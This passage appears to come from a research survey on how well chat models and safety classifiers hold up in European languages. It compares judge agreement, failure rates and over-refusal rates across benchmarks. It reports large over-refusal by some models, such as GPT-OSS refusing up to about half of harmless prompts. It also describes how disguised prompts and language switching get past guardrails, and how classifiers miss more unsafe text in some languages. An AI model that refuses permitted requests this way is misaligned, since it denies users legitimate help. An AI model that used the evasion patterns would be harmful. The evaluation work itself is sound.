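Zhang and colleagues checked how well GPT-5.2 agreed with people, but did not correct the failure rates they reported. Two of the authors labelled 300 answers, 30 in each of ten languages. One agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe in 93.2% of cases, and the other in 96.6%.

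Two judges who label nearly everything safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two raters' kappas with GPT-5.2 were 0.80 and 0.83, although another table in the paper gives 0.82 and 0.93, apparently for the same answers.

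English and Italian were the only EU languages in this check. The kappas were 0.92 and 1.00 in English, and 0.74 and 0.90 in Italian. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but for Italian the raters relied on Google Translate, so they may have missed the same nuances that a model judge would miss.

Thirty answers are also far too few to detect the errors in the worked example. If 25 of them were harmless and the judge got all 25 right, its false alarm rate could still be above 10%. A high kappa offers little reassurance either. The judge in the example would have a kappa with flawless raters of 0.88 in English and 0.71 in Latvian. Researchers would normally call both values good, but the judge still creates a false gap of 1.65 points.

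Krasnodębska and colleagues manually checked 1,200 refusals sampled from RefusEU and found them all safe. Two classifiers had already labelled these refusals safe, so the check provides little evidence of how the judges handle unclear answers from a model under test.

RefusEU's failure rates are more useful evidence, because a low measured rate limits how many false alarms the judges can have raised. Krasnodębska and colleagues took the copy of Llama 3.1 70B without a refusal mechanism and trained it on refusals in all 12 languages. Its measured failure rate in Latvian was then 1.1%, so the judges cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of those answers. The 3% in the worked example is therefore too high for these judges, at least on clear refusals. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, which had a measured failure rate of 5.6% in Latvian, may give more half-compliant answers, which are harder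 to judge.

The judges' sensitivity is harder to measure. Before the retraining, the copy's measured failure rate was 81% in English and 89% in Polish but only 50% in German. The judges may have missed many harmful German answers, but it is also possible that the copy remained more cautious in German or that the German questions were easier to answer harmlessly. Even if the judges missed half of the harmful answers, the ordinary model's German failure rate would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.7%, still far below its English rate of 3.3%.

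### Agreement between model judges

Comparing model judges is much cheaper than using human raters, and it can show whether a gap depends on the choice of judge. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge 5,000 answers that their main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, had already labelled. The answers came from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model. About half were responses to harmful prompts and the rest to harmless ones.

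The judges often disagreed about harm. Llama Guard 4 had a kappa of 0.40 with Safeguard, and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.46. Of the 1,134 answers that Safeguard labelled harmful, Llama 3.3 labelled 611 harmless. It labelled only 29 answers harmful that Safeguard had labelled harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that Safeguard is stricter and also labels answers harmful if they comply only partly or have both good and bad uses.

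A strict judge doesn't necessarily create a gap between languages, so it matters more whether the gaps remain when the judge changes. The table shows the failure rate for translated prompts minus the rate for English ones, in percentage points. The figures are for the two models before Neuwinger and colleagues gave them any extra safety training. WildGuardMix supplied the seeds for MSafeTemp's second collection.

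| Model and source of prompts | Safeguard | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, HarmBench | +4.1 | +3.5 | −1.6 |
| Apertus 8B, WildGuardMix | +5.5 | +6.3 | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | +5.7 | +10.5 | +8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuardMix | −0.2 | +4.0 | −2.8 |

With Safeguard as the judge, there was a gap in three of the four cases. The gap also appeared in all three with Llama 3.3 as the judge, and in two with Llama Guard 4. Neuwinger and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4's estimate for the third too noisy to be conclusive. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, it ranges from 5.7 to 10.5 points depending on the judge, although some of this variation must be due to chance.

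All three judges could still make the same mistakes in the same languages, and only human labels would reveal that. Both alternative judges and one of the two models they judged come from Meta.

Agreement between the judges about harm was lower outside English. Between Safeguard and Llama Guard 4, kappa fell from 0.53 in English to 0.40 in high-resource languages and 0.31 in low-resource ones. Between Safeguard and Llama 3.3, it fell from 0.59 to 0.44 and 0.42. Either at least one judge in each pair is less reliable outside English, or more of the non-English answers are borderline. The high-resource and low-resource groups mix European and other languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues give no figures for single languages. Their human raters rated prompts in English, Bulgarian, Croatian, French, German and Greek, but did not rate answers.

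Zhang and colleagues did not find the same drop for Italian. Agreement between GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.78 in both Italian and English, and lowest in Javanese, at 0.66. In RefusEU, the judges' agreement on the questions was if anything steadier in Lithuanian, Latvian and Slovak than in some larger languages. But nearly all of those questions were meant to be unsafe, which probably makes them easier to label than answers that mix refusal with help.

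Judges agree much better on whether a model has refused than on whether its answer is harmful. For harmless prompts, the kappa between Safeguard and Llama 3.3 was 0.89 in English, 0.94 in high-resource languages and 0.84 in low-resource ones. Comparisons of over-refusal between languages may therefore depend less on the choice of judge than comparisons of harm.

### Answers that are safe because the model did not understand

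A model that misunderstands a harmful question may give a useless reply. The judge correctly labels the reply harmless, but the low failure rate then comes from poor language skills rather than a working guardrail. This could hide a gap that would appear once the model learned the language better.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in xAI's Grok models, which failed more often in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. They had GPT-4.1-mini flag replies that showed the model had not understood the language, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the prompt. It flagged 4.0% of Javanese replies, 1.8% of Swahili replies, and 0.6 to 0.7% of Bengali and English replies.

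The researchers then removed these replies, along with invalid and blocked ones, from the total. The failure rate rose from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English, so visible misunderstanding explains very little of the difference. However, the check could not detect every case, because its instructions classed any refusal of a harmful request as genuine. A model that recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest would have passed.

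English was the only EU language this check covered. The problem seems most likely in Irish and Maltese, which have by far the least web text of the 24 EU languages, and least likely in languages such as German and French. The language of the reply is not a reliable sign of the problem. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, the safest model they tested on RefusEU, almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the question.

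## How often do chat models fail in European languages?

The failure rate depends at least as much on the model as on the language. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to less than 2% of RefusEU's questions in each of the 12 languages. Mistral Nemo gave harmful answers to more than a third of the questions even in English. A single model's failure rate can still differ by 20 or 30 percentage points between languages, and English is not always the safest.

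### Failure rates on RefusEU

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran their test questions on seven open models from 2024 and 2025, in the form their developers released. The table shows the failure rates in percent.

| Language | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral Nemo | Mistral Small 24B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.29 | 0.60 | 3.07 | 6.71 | 37.64 | 5.40 | 0.00 |
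| German | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 2.79 | 11.36 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| French | 0.93 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 4.93 | 21.71 | 4.25 | 1.90 |
| Italian | 2.29 | 2.85 | 4.92 | 7.71 | 26.21 | 13.95 | 1.30 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 2.90 | 3.36 | 5.43 | 35.71 | 7.50 | 0.15 |
| Portuguese | 1.79 | 3.55 | 2.50 | 6.57 | 15.50 | 7.75 | 0.75 |
| Polish | 3.29 | 2.25 | 1.43 | 5.21 | 35.57 | 8.95 | 0.05 |
| Czech | 2.79 | 12.95 | 3.57 | 11.79 | 36.43 | 9.35 | 1.50 |
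| Slovak | 2.43 | 12.15 | 3.71 | 16.36 | 37.64 | 10.30 | 1.45 |
| Slovenian | 7.43 | 33.65 | 5.14 | 23.36 | 42.50 | 14.80 | 1.35 |
| Lithuanian | 4.93 | 15.40 | 3.93 | 22.29 | 28.14 | 8.05 | 1.00 |
| Latvian | 5.64 | 34.55 | 4.43 | 20.71 | 31.71 | 14.35 | 1.60 |

In both German and French, five of the seven models failed less often than in English, and the other two failed at most 1.9 points more often. Slovenian is the only language in which all seven failed more often than in English. In Latvian, every model except Mistral Nemo did.

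The smaller model in each pair has much larger gaps. Llama 3.1 8B failed 34 points more often in Latvian than in English, compared with 2.4 points for the 70B version. Qwen2.5 7B has a gap of almost 17 points in Slovenian, compared with about 2 points for the 14B version. Mistral Nemo failed less often in Latvian than in English, but its guardrails are weak in every language.

The rates for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-OSS may come from a different version of the RefusEU test set. The set has 1,400 questions per language, but these three models' rates are all multiples of 0.05%, which fits 2,000 questions rather than 1,400. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not explain the difference. If so, it is still reasonable to compare languages within one model, but less reasonable to compare these three models with the other four.

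The paper also reports two different sets of results for the two Llama models. In an appendix, the Polish rate for Llama 3.1 8B is 13.21% instead of 2.25%, and the French rate for the 70B model is 2.80% instead of 0.93%. The table here uses the main results because their averages match the individual rates, while the appendix's averages for these models don't. The choice changes little for most languages, but for Llama 3.1 8B it determines whether the Polish rate is close to the Spanish rate or to the Czech and Slovak rates.

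Results on other prompts make the low Polish figure look doubtful. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts, two existing collections for measuring toxic output. On RTP-LX, it failed on 2.3% of the prompts in English, 1.7% in French, 3.9% in German, 7.7% in Polish, 10.0% in Latvian and 11.0% in Slovenian. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, it failed on 4.8% in English and 11.5% in Polish. The languages rank in a similar order to RefusEU except for Polish, which has a gap with English of 5 to 7 points on these prompts. The Latvian gap is under 8 points on RTP-LX, compared with 34 on RefusEU, so part of the RefusEU gap probably comes from its particular questions.

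RefusEU's questions also seem to draw out harm more readily in some languages than in others, since the copy of Llama 3.1 70B without a refusal mechanism failed far less often in German than in English. Dividing the ordinary model's failure rate by the copy's rate gives a rough estimate of the share of potential harm that got past the refusals. The result is 4.1% in English, 0.7% in German, 1.7% in French and 3.7% in Polish, but about 10% in Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. After this correction, German still does much better than English, but the Baltic languages look worse relative to English than before. The Latvian rate rises from 1.7 to 2.4 times the English rate.

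For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 0.8% in English and 64% in Latvian. The estimate is crude because disabling refusals can change a model's other behaviour, but it suggests that refusals stopped only about a third of the harmful answers this model could have given in Latvian.

Many of those answers were probably hard to read. On 50 ordinary writing tasks per language, a model judge gave Llama 3.1 8B an average of 4.2 out of 5 for fluency in English and 1.7 in Latvian. The 70B model got 3.4 in Latvian. A harmful answer in broken Latvian still counts as a failure, though it may be less useful.

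### From English to translated prompts in MSafeTemp

RefusEU has no harmless prompts, so it cannot measure over-refusal. MSafeTemp measures both failures and over-refusal, and Neuwinger and colleagues used it to test newer open models. The table gives their results, in percent, for the prompts based on HarmBench.

| Model | Failure rate, original English | Failure rate, English templates | Failure rate, translated | Over-refusal |
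|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

The first column is for HarmBench's 200 requests as written. The second is for English prompts that were reworded and had their blanks filled in the same way as the translated ones, so it is the fairer baseline. The last two columns are averages over languages, including many from outside Europe.

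Olmo is the clearest case of a model that looks safe only in English. It gave no harmful answers to the 200 original requests and almost none to the English templates, but it failed on 13.7% of the translated prompts. Apertus 70B's failure rate was nearly 8 percentage points higher on the translated prompts than on the English templates.

Llama 3.3's failure rate instead fell, from 13.0% on the original requests to 5.3% on the translated prompts. Part of that drop comes from the rewording, since the model failed on only 8.0% of the English templates. The 13.0% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 200 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5% to 18.0%.

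Results were mostly similar on the second collection, which has 500 seeds from WildGuardMix in 44 languages. Olmo's failure rate rose from 2.8% on the original English prompts to 10.7% on the translated ones, and that of Apertus 70B rose from 3.2% to 14.2%, while Llama's fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. Gemma failed more often in English on HarmBench, but on WildGuardMix it failed more often in translation (3.2%, compared with 0.8% in English). HarmBench's requests are short and direct, whereas many of WildGuardMix's are long role-plays or otherwise disguised, so Gemma's guardrails may handle disguised requests better in English than in translation, and direct ones worse.

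Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS had failure rates below 1% on both collections, but GPT-OSS also refused 32% of the harmless prompts based on HarmBench and 45% of those based on WildGuardMix. The second figure excludes about a quarter of the harmless prompts, on which the model hit its length limit while still reasoning and never answered. Its low failure rates on RefusEU are probably partly due to the same tendency to refuse. Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts based on HarmBench, but 17% of those based on WildGuardMix. These over-refusal rates are probably somewhat too high for every model because some prompts are mislabelled.

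Larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 failed less often on RefusEU, but the 70B version of Apertus failed more often on translated prompts than the 8B version. The newer Apertus v1.5 8B had a far lower failure rate than either of them, but it also refused a quarter of the harmless prompts.

### Rates in individual EU languages

The next table shows the HarmBench results by EU language. Each cell gives the failure rate and then the over-refusal rate, both in percent. The English row uses the English templates, and the last row is a simple average of the 23 other official EU languages.

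| Language | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Apertus 70B | Apertus v1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 / 11.7 | 8.0 / 0.7 | 6.0 / 4.1 | 5.3 / 15.2 | 0.3 / 33.0 |
| German | 3.9 / 4.4 | 1.3 / 5.5 | 2.9 / 1.7 | 8.8 / 7.8 | 0.1 / 36.0 |
| French | 2.4 / 11.3 | 1.4 / 9.6 | 3.5 / 5.3 | 3.7 / 11.8 | 0.7 / 27.8 |
| Dutch | 6.6 / 3.9 | 0.4 / 27.8 | 4.8 / 2.7 | 7.2 / 6.4 | 0.5 / 25.2 |
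| Polish | 12.5 / 5.1 | 6.0 / 5.5 | 2.7 / 3.5 | 19.5 / 3.5 | 0.9 / 25.9 |
| Greek | 24.4 / 1.3 | 10.2 / 2.9 | 3.0 / 1.7 | 10.0 / 6.3 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Hungarian | 21.9 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 8.6 | 2.3 / 3.6 | 24.0 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 20.5 |
| Latvian | 23.8 / 2.0 | 3.4 / 10.8 | 4.9 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 1.8 / 23.7 |
| Irish | 14.9 / 0.5 | 3.8 / 4.0 | 6.4 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 2.5 | 5.0 / 13.1 |
| Maltese | 17.0 / 1.8 | 2.9 / 6.9 | 5.4 / 3.2 | 14.1 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 6.5 |
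| EU average | 12.9 / 4.5 | 3.1 / 9.7 | 4.2 / 3.3 | 13.1 / 5.3 | 1.4 / 25.7 |

The over-refusal rates explain much of Llama's odd result. It refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts in English and 28% in Dutch. The pattern is stronger on WildGuardMix, where Llama failed on 11.9% of the harmful templates and refused 1.3% of the harmless ones in English, compared with 0.6% and 47% in Hungarian. Llama is much less inclined to refuse anything in English, so it is not necessarily worse at recognising harm there. In Greek, however, Llama's failure and over-refusal rates on HarmBench are both higher than in English. If the prompts are equally clear in both languages, this suggests that Llama has more difficulty telling harmful from harmless requests in Greek.

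Olmo shows the reverse pattern. It refused 11.7% of the harmless prompts in English but only 0.5% in Hungarian and 1.3% in Greek, so at least part of its higher failure rate in those languages comes from being less ready to refuse. French allows a cleaner comparison because Olmo's over-refusal rate is nearly the same as in English, and its failure rate there is about 2 points higher. For someone deciding whether to use Olmo in Hungary, the 21.9% failure rate matters whatever its cause. But a developer might find a low readiness to refuse easier to fix than an inability to recognise harm in Hungarian.

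Gemma had lower rates of both errors in German, Polish and Greek than in English, so it seems to have handled those three languages better, at least on HarmBench.

Qwen3.5 failed on fewer than 1% of the prompts in every EU language. GPT-OSS exceeded 1% only in Maltese (1.1%) and Irish (1.7%), the two EU languages with the least web text. It refused 20% of harmless prompts in Maltese, compared with 36% in English. The same pattern was stronger in Apertus v1.5, which had its highest failure rates and lowest over-refusal rates in Irish and Maltese. But the amount of web text in a language does not predict Apertus 70B's failure rates well, since it failed more often in Polish and Hungarian than in Latvian, Irish or Maltese.

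Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since all the prompts in a language come from the same 200 requests. For the English templates, Neuwinger and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 9.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3% to 12.7%. Failure rates are also hard to compare between test sets. The same model failed on only 0.6% of RefusEU's English questions, but RefusEU and MSafeTemp use different prompts and judges.

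Politeness norms could affect the French figures. Government AI safety institutes, including those of the EU and France, took part in a joint test in ten languages. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), notes that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite. A judge that looks for an explicit "no" might miss these indirect refusals and undercount over-refusals in French.

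### Prompts with local references

Most models failed less often on prompts that named local groups, events or organisations. On HarmBench, the average failure rate fell from 13.1% to 5.9% for Apertus 70B and from 5.2% to 2.6% for Llama 3.3, with smaller falls for Olmo, Gemma and Qwen3.5. The rate hardly changed for GPT-OSS and rose from 10.1% to 12.4% for Apertus 8B. On WildGuardMix, six of the seven models failed less often with local references, and Olmo's rate stayed about the same.

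The effect of local references varied by model and language. In German, they raised the failure rate of Apertus 8B from 7.7% to 16.9% but lowered Olmo's from 3.9% to 0.9%. For Apertus 70B, they lowered the rate from 19.5% to 8.0% in Polish but raised it from 16.6% to 23.6% in Slovak.

A different mix of topics could explain much of the fall in failure rates when prompts name a local group, so the fall does not show that naming a group makes a request easier to refuse. The averages above appear to compare the minority of templates that could take a local term with all the translated prompts, and the two sets probably contain different kinds of requests. For example, a request to harass someone has an obvious place for a local group, while a request for malicious code often does not. Apertus 70B failed on 24.9% of the translated prompts about cybercrime and on only 2.3% of those about harassment.

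A smaller comparison supports this explanation. Neuwinger and colleagues used the same requests in 12 languages and changed only whether the blanks were filled with generic or local terms. Apertus 8B failed on 11.2% of the prompts with generic terms and 13.1% of those with local terms. For Olmo, the rates were 14.0% and 13.3%. Letting the generating model reword the rest of the prompt around the local term changed these rates by only about one percentage point.

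### Disguised requests and repeated attempts

Most of the rates above are for undisguised requests. Neuwinger and colleagues also put HarmBench prompts with local references inside texts designed to get past guardrails, and ran 300 of these per language in 58 languages. Apertus v1.5 8B failed on 24.6% of them, compared with 1.8% of local prompts without the disguise. The failure rate was 30.9% for Apertus 70B, 16.6% for Olmo and 10.3% for Llama 3.3. EuroLLM 22B, a model built for European languages, failed on 22.1%. Gemma failed on 2.0%, and Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS each failed on 0.2% or less.

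Disguising harmless requests also made some of the safer models more likely to refuse them. GPT-OSS refused 56% of the disguised harmless prompts and Qwen3.5 refused 31%. Apertus v1.5 had refused a quarter of the undisguised harmless prompts but refused only 9% of the disguised ones, so its tendency to refuse plain requests did not carry over to disguised ones. The test had no English version of the disguised harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether disguises work better in other languages.

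An average failure rate also understates how often a persistent user can get a harmful answer. Each HarmBench request has roughly 870 versions across languages, wordings and generic terms. Olmo gave no harmful answer to any of the 200 original requests, but it gave one to at least one version of every request. The same happened with 42% of the requests Qwen3.5 had refused, although its average failure rate was 0.4%. These figures matter mainly for deliberate misuse, since someone seeking instructions can switch languages and try again. They are a poor measure of how well a model protects someone who asks once in Polish.

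### Closed models and published grades

RefusEU and MSafeTemp cover only open models, so neither gives a failure rate for the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in any EU language. Results for Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are not a good substitute, because closed products can use different models and their operators may add separate safety classifiers.

The closed-model figures from Friedrich et al. and Kanepajs et al. are for versions from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

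*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) quotes further European results from a 2025 paper by Derner and Batistič. The average failure rate across that paper's models was 4.7% in English, 4.0% in French, 3.7% in German and 1.3% in Spanish. The models refused between 81% and 86% of the prompts in each language. Like the M-ALERT results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, these figures show no consistent disadvantage for large European languages. The English rate is identical to the one Shukla and colleagues report for their own, separate English test, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. In their test of three open models, the failure rate was 22% in Gujarati, so the absence of a gap in French or German is weak evidence about languages with less text.

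Some safety results are reported as grades instead of failure rates. MLCommons, an industry consortium, added French to its AILuminate safety benchmark in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). One of the French results, MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, grades the model and a filter on its answers together as "Very Good" overall, the second highest of five grades.

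"Very Good" means that a system gives fewer than half as many violating answers as a reference system, which MLCommons builds from two of the safest small open models. By the boundaries on the results page, the grade covers failure rates from 0.1% to about 5% for hate and from 0.1% to about 15% for weapons of mass destruction. A system could therefore get "Very Good" in both French and English and still fail several times as often in one as in the other. Measuring the language gap would require the failure rates in both languages, on prompts of similar difficulty.

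## How well do separate safety classifiers work in European languages?

Most of the failure rates above are for chat models on their own. In a finished product, a safety classifier may still stop a harmful prompt that the model would have answered, so weak refusals in Polish matter less if the classifier works well in Polish. But classifiers can have language gaps too, and these are harder to see because most papers report F1 scores instead of miss rates.

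### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives a text a score, usually the probability that the text is unsafe, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Some classifiers are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of the word "unsafe". Others are smaller networks whose final layer gives each label a probability. The rule for flagging can be more complicated when a classifier reads an answer while the chat model is still writing it. An early version of the classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flagged an answer once the score for a single word or word fragment reached 0.91, or the scores for three in a row reached 0.86.

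Suppose a developer chooses a threshold of 0.50 because it gives a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2% in English. The same threshold can give quite different rates in Polish. The table shows two hypothetical cases. In both, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Language and scores | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
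|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 5% | 2% |
| Polish, all scores half a unit lower | 0.50 | 12.6% | 0.5% |
| Polish, all scores half a unit lower | 0.38 | 5% | 2% |
| Polish, unsafe texts half a unit lower and safe texts half a unit higher | 0.50 | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| Polish, unsafe texts half a unit lower and safe texts half a unit higher | 0.38 | 5% | 14.6% |

If Polish texts all score lower than English ones but the classifier still separates safe from unsafe texts equally well, lowering the threshold solves the problem completely. If the scores of safe and unsafe texts are closer together in Polish than in English, lowering the threshold brings the miss rate back to 5%, but the classifier then flags about one safe text in seven.

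Confidence scores tend to be lower outside English, at least in a related task. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial classifiers sort 1,000 voice-assistant requests by purpose, with each request given in 51 languages. They used a confidence threshold of 0.9 for every language. Among requests that a classifier sorted correctly in both English and another language, the English version reached the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The gap appeared in all 50 other languages, though in some it was only about 2 points. These classifiers chose between 59 purposes rather than between safe and unsafe, so the gap may be a different size for safety classifiers.

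### Why F1 can hide missed texts

A classifier with precision and recall both at 0.90 has an F1 of 0.90. One with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.82 also has an F1 of about 0.90 (2 × 1.00 × 0.82 / 1.82). The first misses 10% of unsafe texts and the second misses 18%. If these were the results for English and Polish, F1 would show no gap, although the classifier would miss nearly twice the share of unsafe texts in Polish.

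In real tests too, a classifier can have similar F1 scores on two datasets but miss very different shares of the unsafe answers. The English classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* had an F1 of 83.5 (out of 100) on answers from the Aegis 2.0 dataset and 83.0 on answers from BeaverTails. It missed 7.9% of the unsafe answers in Aegis 2.0 and 19.4% in BeaverTails. The F1 scores were still close because the false alarm rate was higher on Aegis 2.0, at 27.0% against 18.3%.

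Changing the threshold can also leave F1 almost unchanged. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a strict mode that treats "controversial" texts as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. Switching from strict to loose cannot lower the miss rate or raise the false alarm rate. But *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that on French prompts from RTP-LX, the switch only moves the 4B model's F1 from 90.8 to 90.9.

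Many test sets contain only unsafe texts, and F1 overstates how well a classifier performs on them. A classifier that flagged every text would get an F1 of 100%. Precision is always 100% because there are no safe texts to flag by mistake, so recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 87% means a recall of 77% and a miss rate of 23%.

*BabelSafe* (2026) avoids some of these problems by reporting recall, false alarm rates and F1 for 11 multilingual classifiers. It highlights the best false alarm rates only among classifiers that catch at least half of the unsafe texts, since a classifier that never flags anything raises no false alarms.

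### Classifiers with training data in several languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained three classifiers, with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data in 17 languages. Ten of these are official EU languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish, Czech and Swedish. The training set has 1.91 million examples. About three quarters are machine translations of WildGuardMix, the English collection that also supplied seeds for MSafeTemp, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. The translated examples kept the labels of the English originals.

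NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 covers fewer languages, but its training data includes some local content. To build that data, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (*CultureGuard*, 2025) used a language model to pick out the English examples tied to a particular country or culture, about a quarter of the total. A second model rewrote these in English for each target culture. For example, a question about insults for Australian Aboriginal people became one about French Romani people. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten text was still as safe or unsafe as the original. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the texts into eight languages, including German, French and Spanish. Finally, they translated the texts back into English and dropped those that a classifier now labelled differently.

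Joshi and colleagues tested both classifiers, along with several others, on PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that comes with PolyGuard. It has the same prompts and answers in every language, so the share of unsafe texts is the same and F1 is reasonably comparable between languages. Each cell gives F1 for prompts, then for answers.

| Classifier | English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
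| PolyGuard, 7B version | 87.5 / 77.7 | 84.3 / 73.5 | 84.3 / 73.7 | 85.4 / 71.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 83.9 / 74.3 | 78.9 / 72.6 | 79.3 / 73.3 | 81.2 / 73.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 | 82.7 / 75.8 | 56.6 / 71.7 | 60.1 / 70.7 | 61.0 / 72.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 84.2 / 74.3 | 80.0 / 71.3 | 80.4 / 69.9 | 81.1 / 71.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.2 / 69.6 | 68.1 / 65.6 | 69.7 / 66.5 | 69.9 / 66.5 |
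| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.8 / 66.1 | 60.3 / 55.8 | 62.6 / 56.1 | 65.2 / 55.1 |

English has the highest F1 in every row, for both prompts and answers. For PolyGuard, the difference is 2 to 3 points on prompts and 4 to 6 on answers. Nemotron Safety Guard v2, which has the same base model as v3 but only English safety training data, has the largest differences. On prompts, v2 scores nearly as high as v3 in English but 19 to 22 points lower in the other three languages. Adding safety data in other languages therefore closes most of the gap.

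Translation errors are probably not the main cause of what remains, though they could explain part of it. Kumar and colleagues had people label 50 texts per language, drawn from the training and test sets, as harmful or safe in both English and translation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha between the majority labels for the English and translated versions was at least 0.91 in every EU language tested. Alpha between individual raters was only 0.33 to 0.48, so people often disagreed about whether a text was harmful. A classifier could get close to an F1 of 100 on labels like these only by learning the particular judgments behind them.

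The cultural rewriting seems to have helped a little. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on plain translations and another on the rewritten data. On German, French and Spanish prompts from PolyGuardPrompts, the second model's F1 was 3 to 5 points higher. But its F1 was also almost 4 points higher in English, which presumably needed no rewriting, so local content may not be the reason. On the culture-specific part of their own test, the gains in the three languages were only 1 to 2 points.

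The results differ for prompts that people wrote in each language. Joshi and colleagues report recall on the eight-language collection of human-annotated prompts, all of which are unsafe. Nemotron Safety Guard v3 missed 9.8% of the prompts in English, 6.5% in French and 3.5% in Spanish. PolyGuard missed 9.2%, 7.0% and 4.1%, and Llama Guard 4 missed 53.9%, 43.5% and 42.1%. Of the classifiers in the table, only v2 did worse outside English, missing 18.5% in English, 42.8% in French and 36.7% in Spanish. The prompts are not the same in each language, so the English ones may be subtler. The classifiers may also flag more of everything in French and Spanish, which can't be checked without safe prompts.

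### Newer classifiers

Figures by language are scarce for the newer classifiers. *OpenGuardrails* reports that the 4B version of Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored 92.1 on RTP-LX in English, 90.8 in French, 88.9 in Spanish and 88.0 in Italian. WildGuard, an older classifier trained on English data, scored 93.9 in English but only 74.6 in Italian. The table in *OpenGuardrails* needs some caution because two rows for the smallest Qwen3Guard model have the same name but different figures. However, its figures for Llama Guard 3 in English, French and Spanish are within a point of those in *CultureGuard*.

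*HaloGuard 2.0* lists F1 scores of 78.1 for the 4B Qwen3Guard and 80.0 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts. These scores are averages over all 17 languages, so they can't be used to compare English with the others. Both models score higher on a group of six English tests (83.6 and 80.9), but those tests contain different texts, so the difference may not be due to language.

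HaloGuard 2.0's own multilingual classifier is the only one here with published miss rates and false alarm rates on a parallel test set. It missed 4.6% of unsafe answers in English and an average of 5.8% in ten other European languages (nine EU languages and Russian). Its false alarm rate was 4.7% in English and averaged 5.2% in the other languages. The test set has about 284 unsafe answers per language, so the difference in miss rates is an average of three or four answers per language.

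Miss rates on new texts are probably higher than these. The developers generated new training examples from cases that the classifier got wrong on this same test. The training set contains none of the test's prompts and answers, but the extra round of training cut the average miss rate over the 17 languages from 31.7% to 7.5%. Some of that improvement may be specific to the kinds of mistakes in this test. The small gap between English and the other European languages could also be larger on an independent test.

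### Languages missing from the safety data

PolyGuard has no training data in more than half of the official EU languages. The data could be translated into all of them, but a classifier may also be able to apply what it learned in one language to another. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to choose training languages that would make this transfer work. They started with XLM-R, a network already trained on text in 100 languages, and translated a set of harmful prompts into each of those languages. They then averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts for each language and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. One group contains most of the Slavic and Baltic languages, along with Hungarian, Finnish and Estonian.

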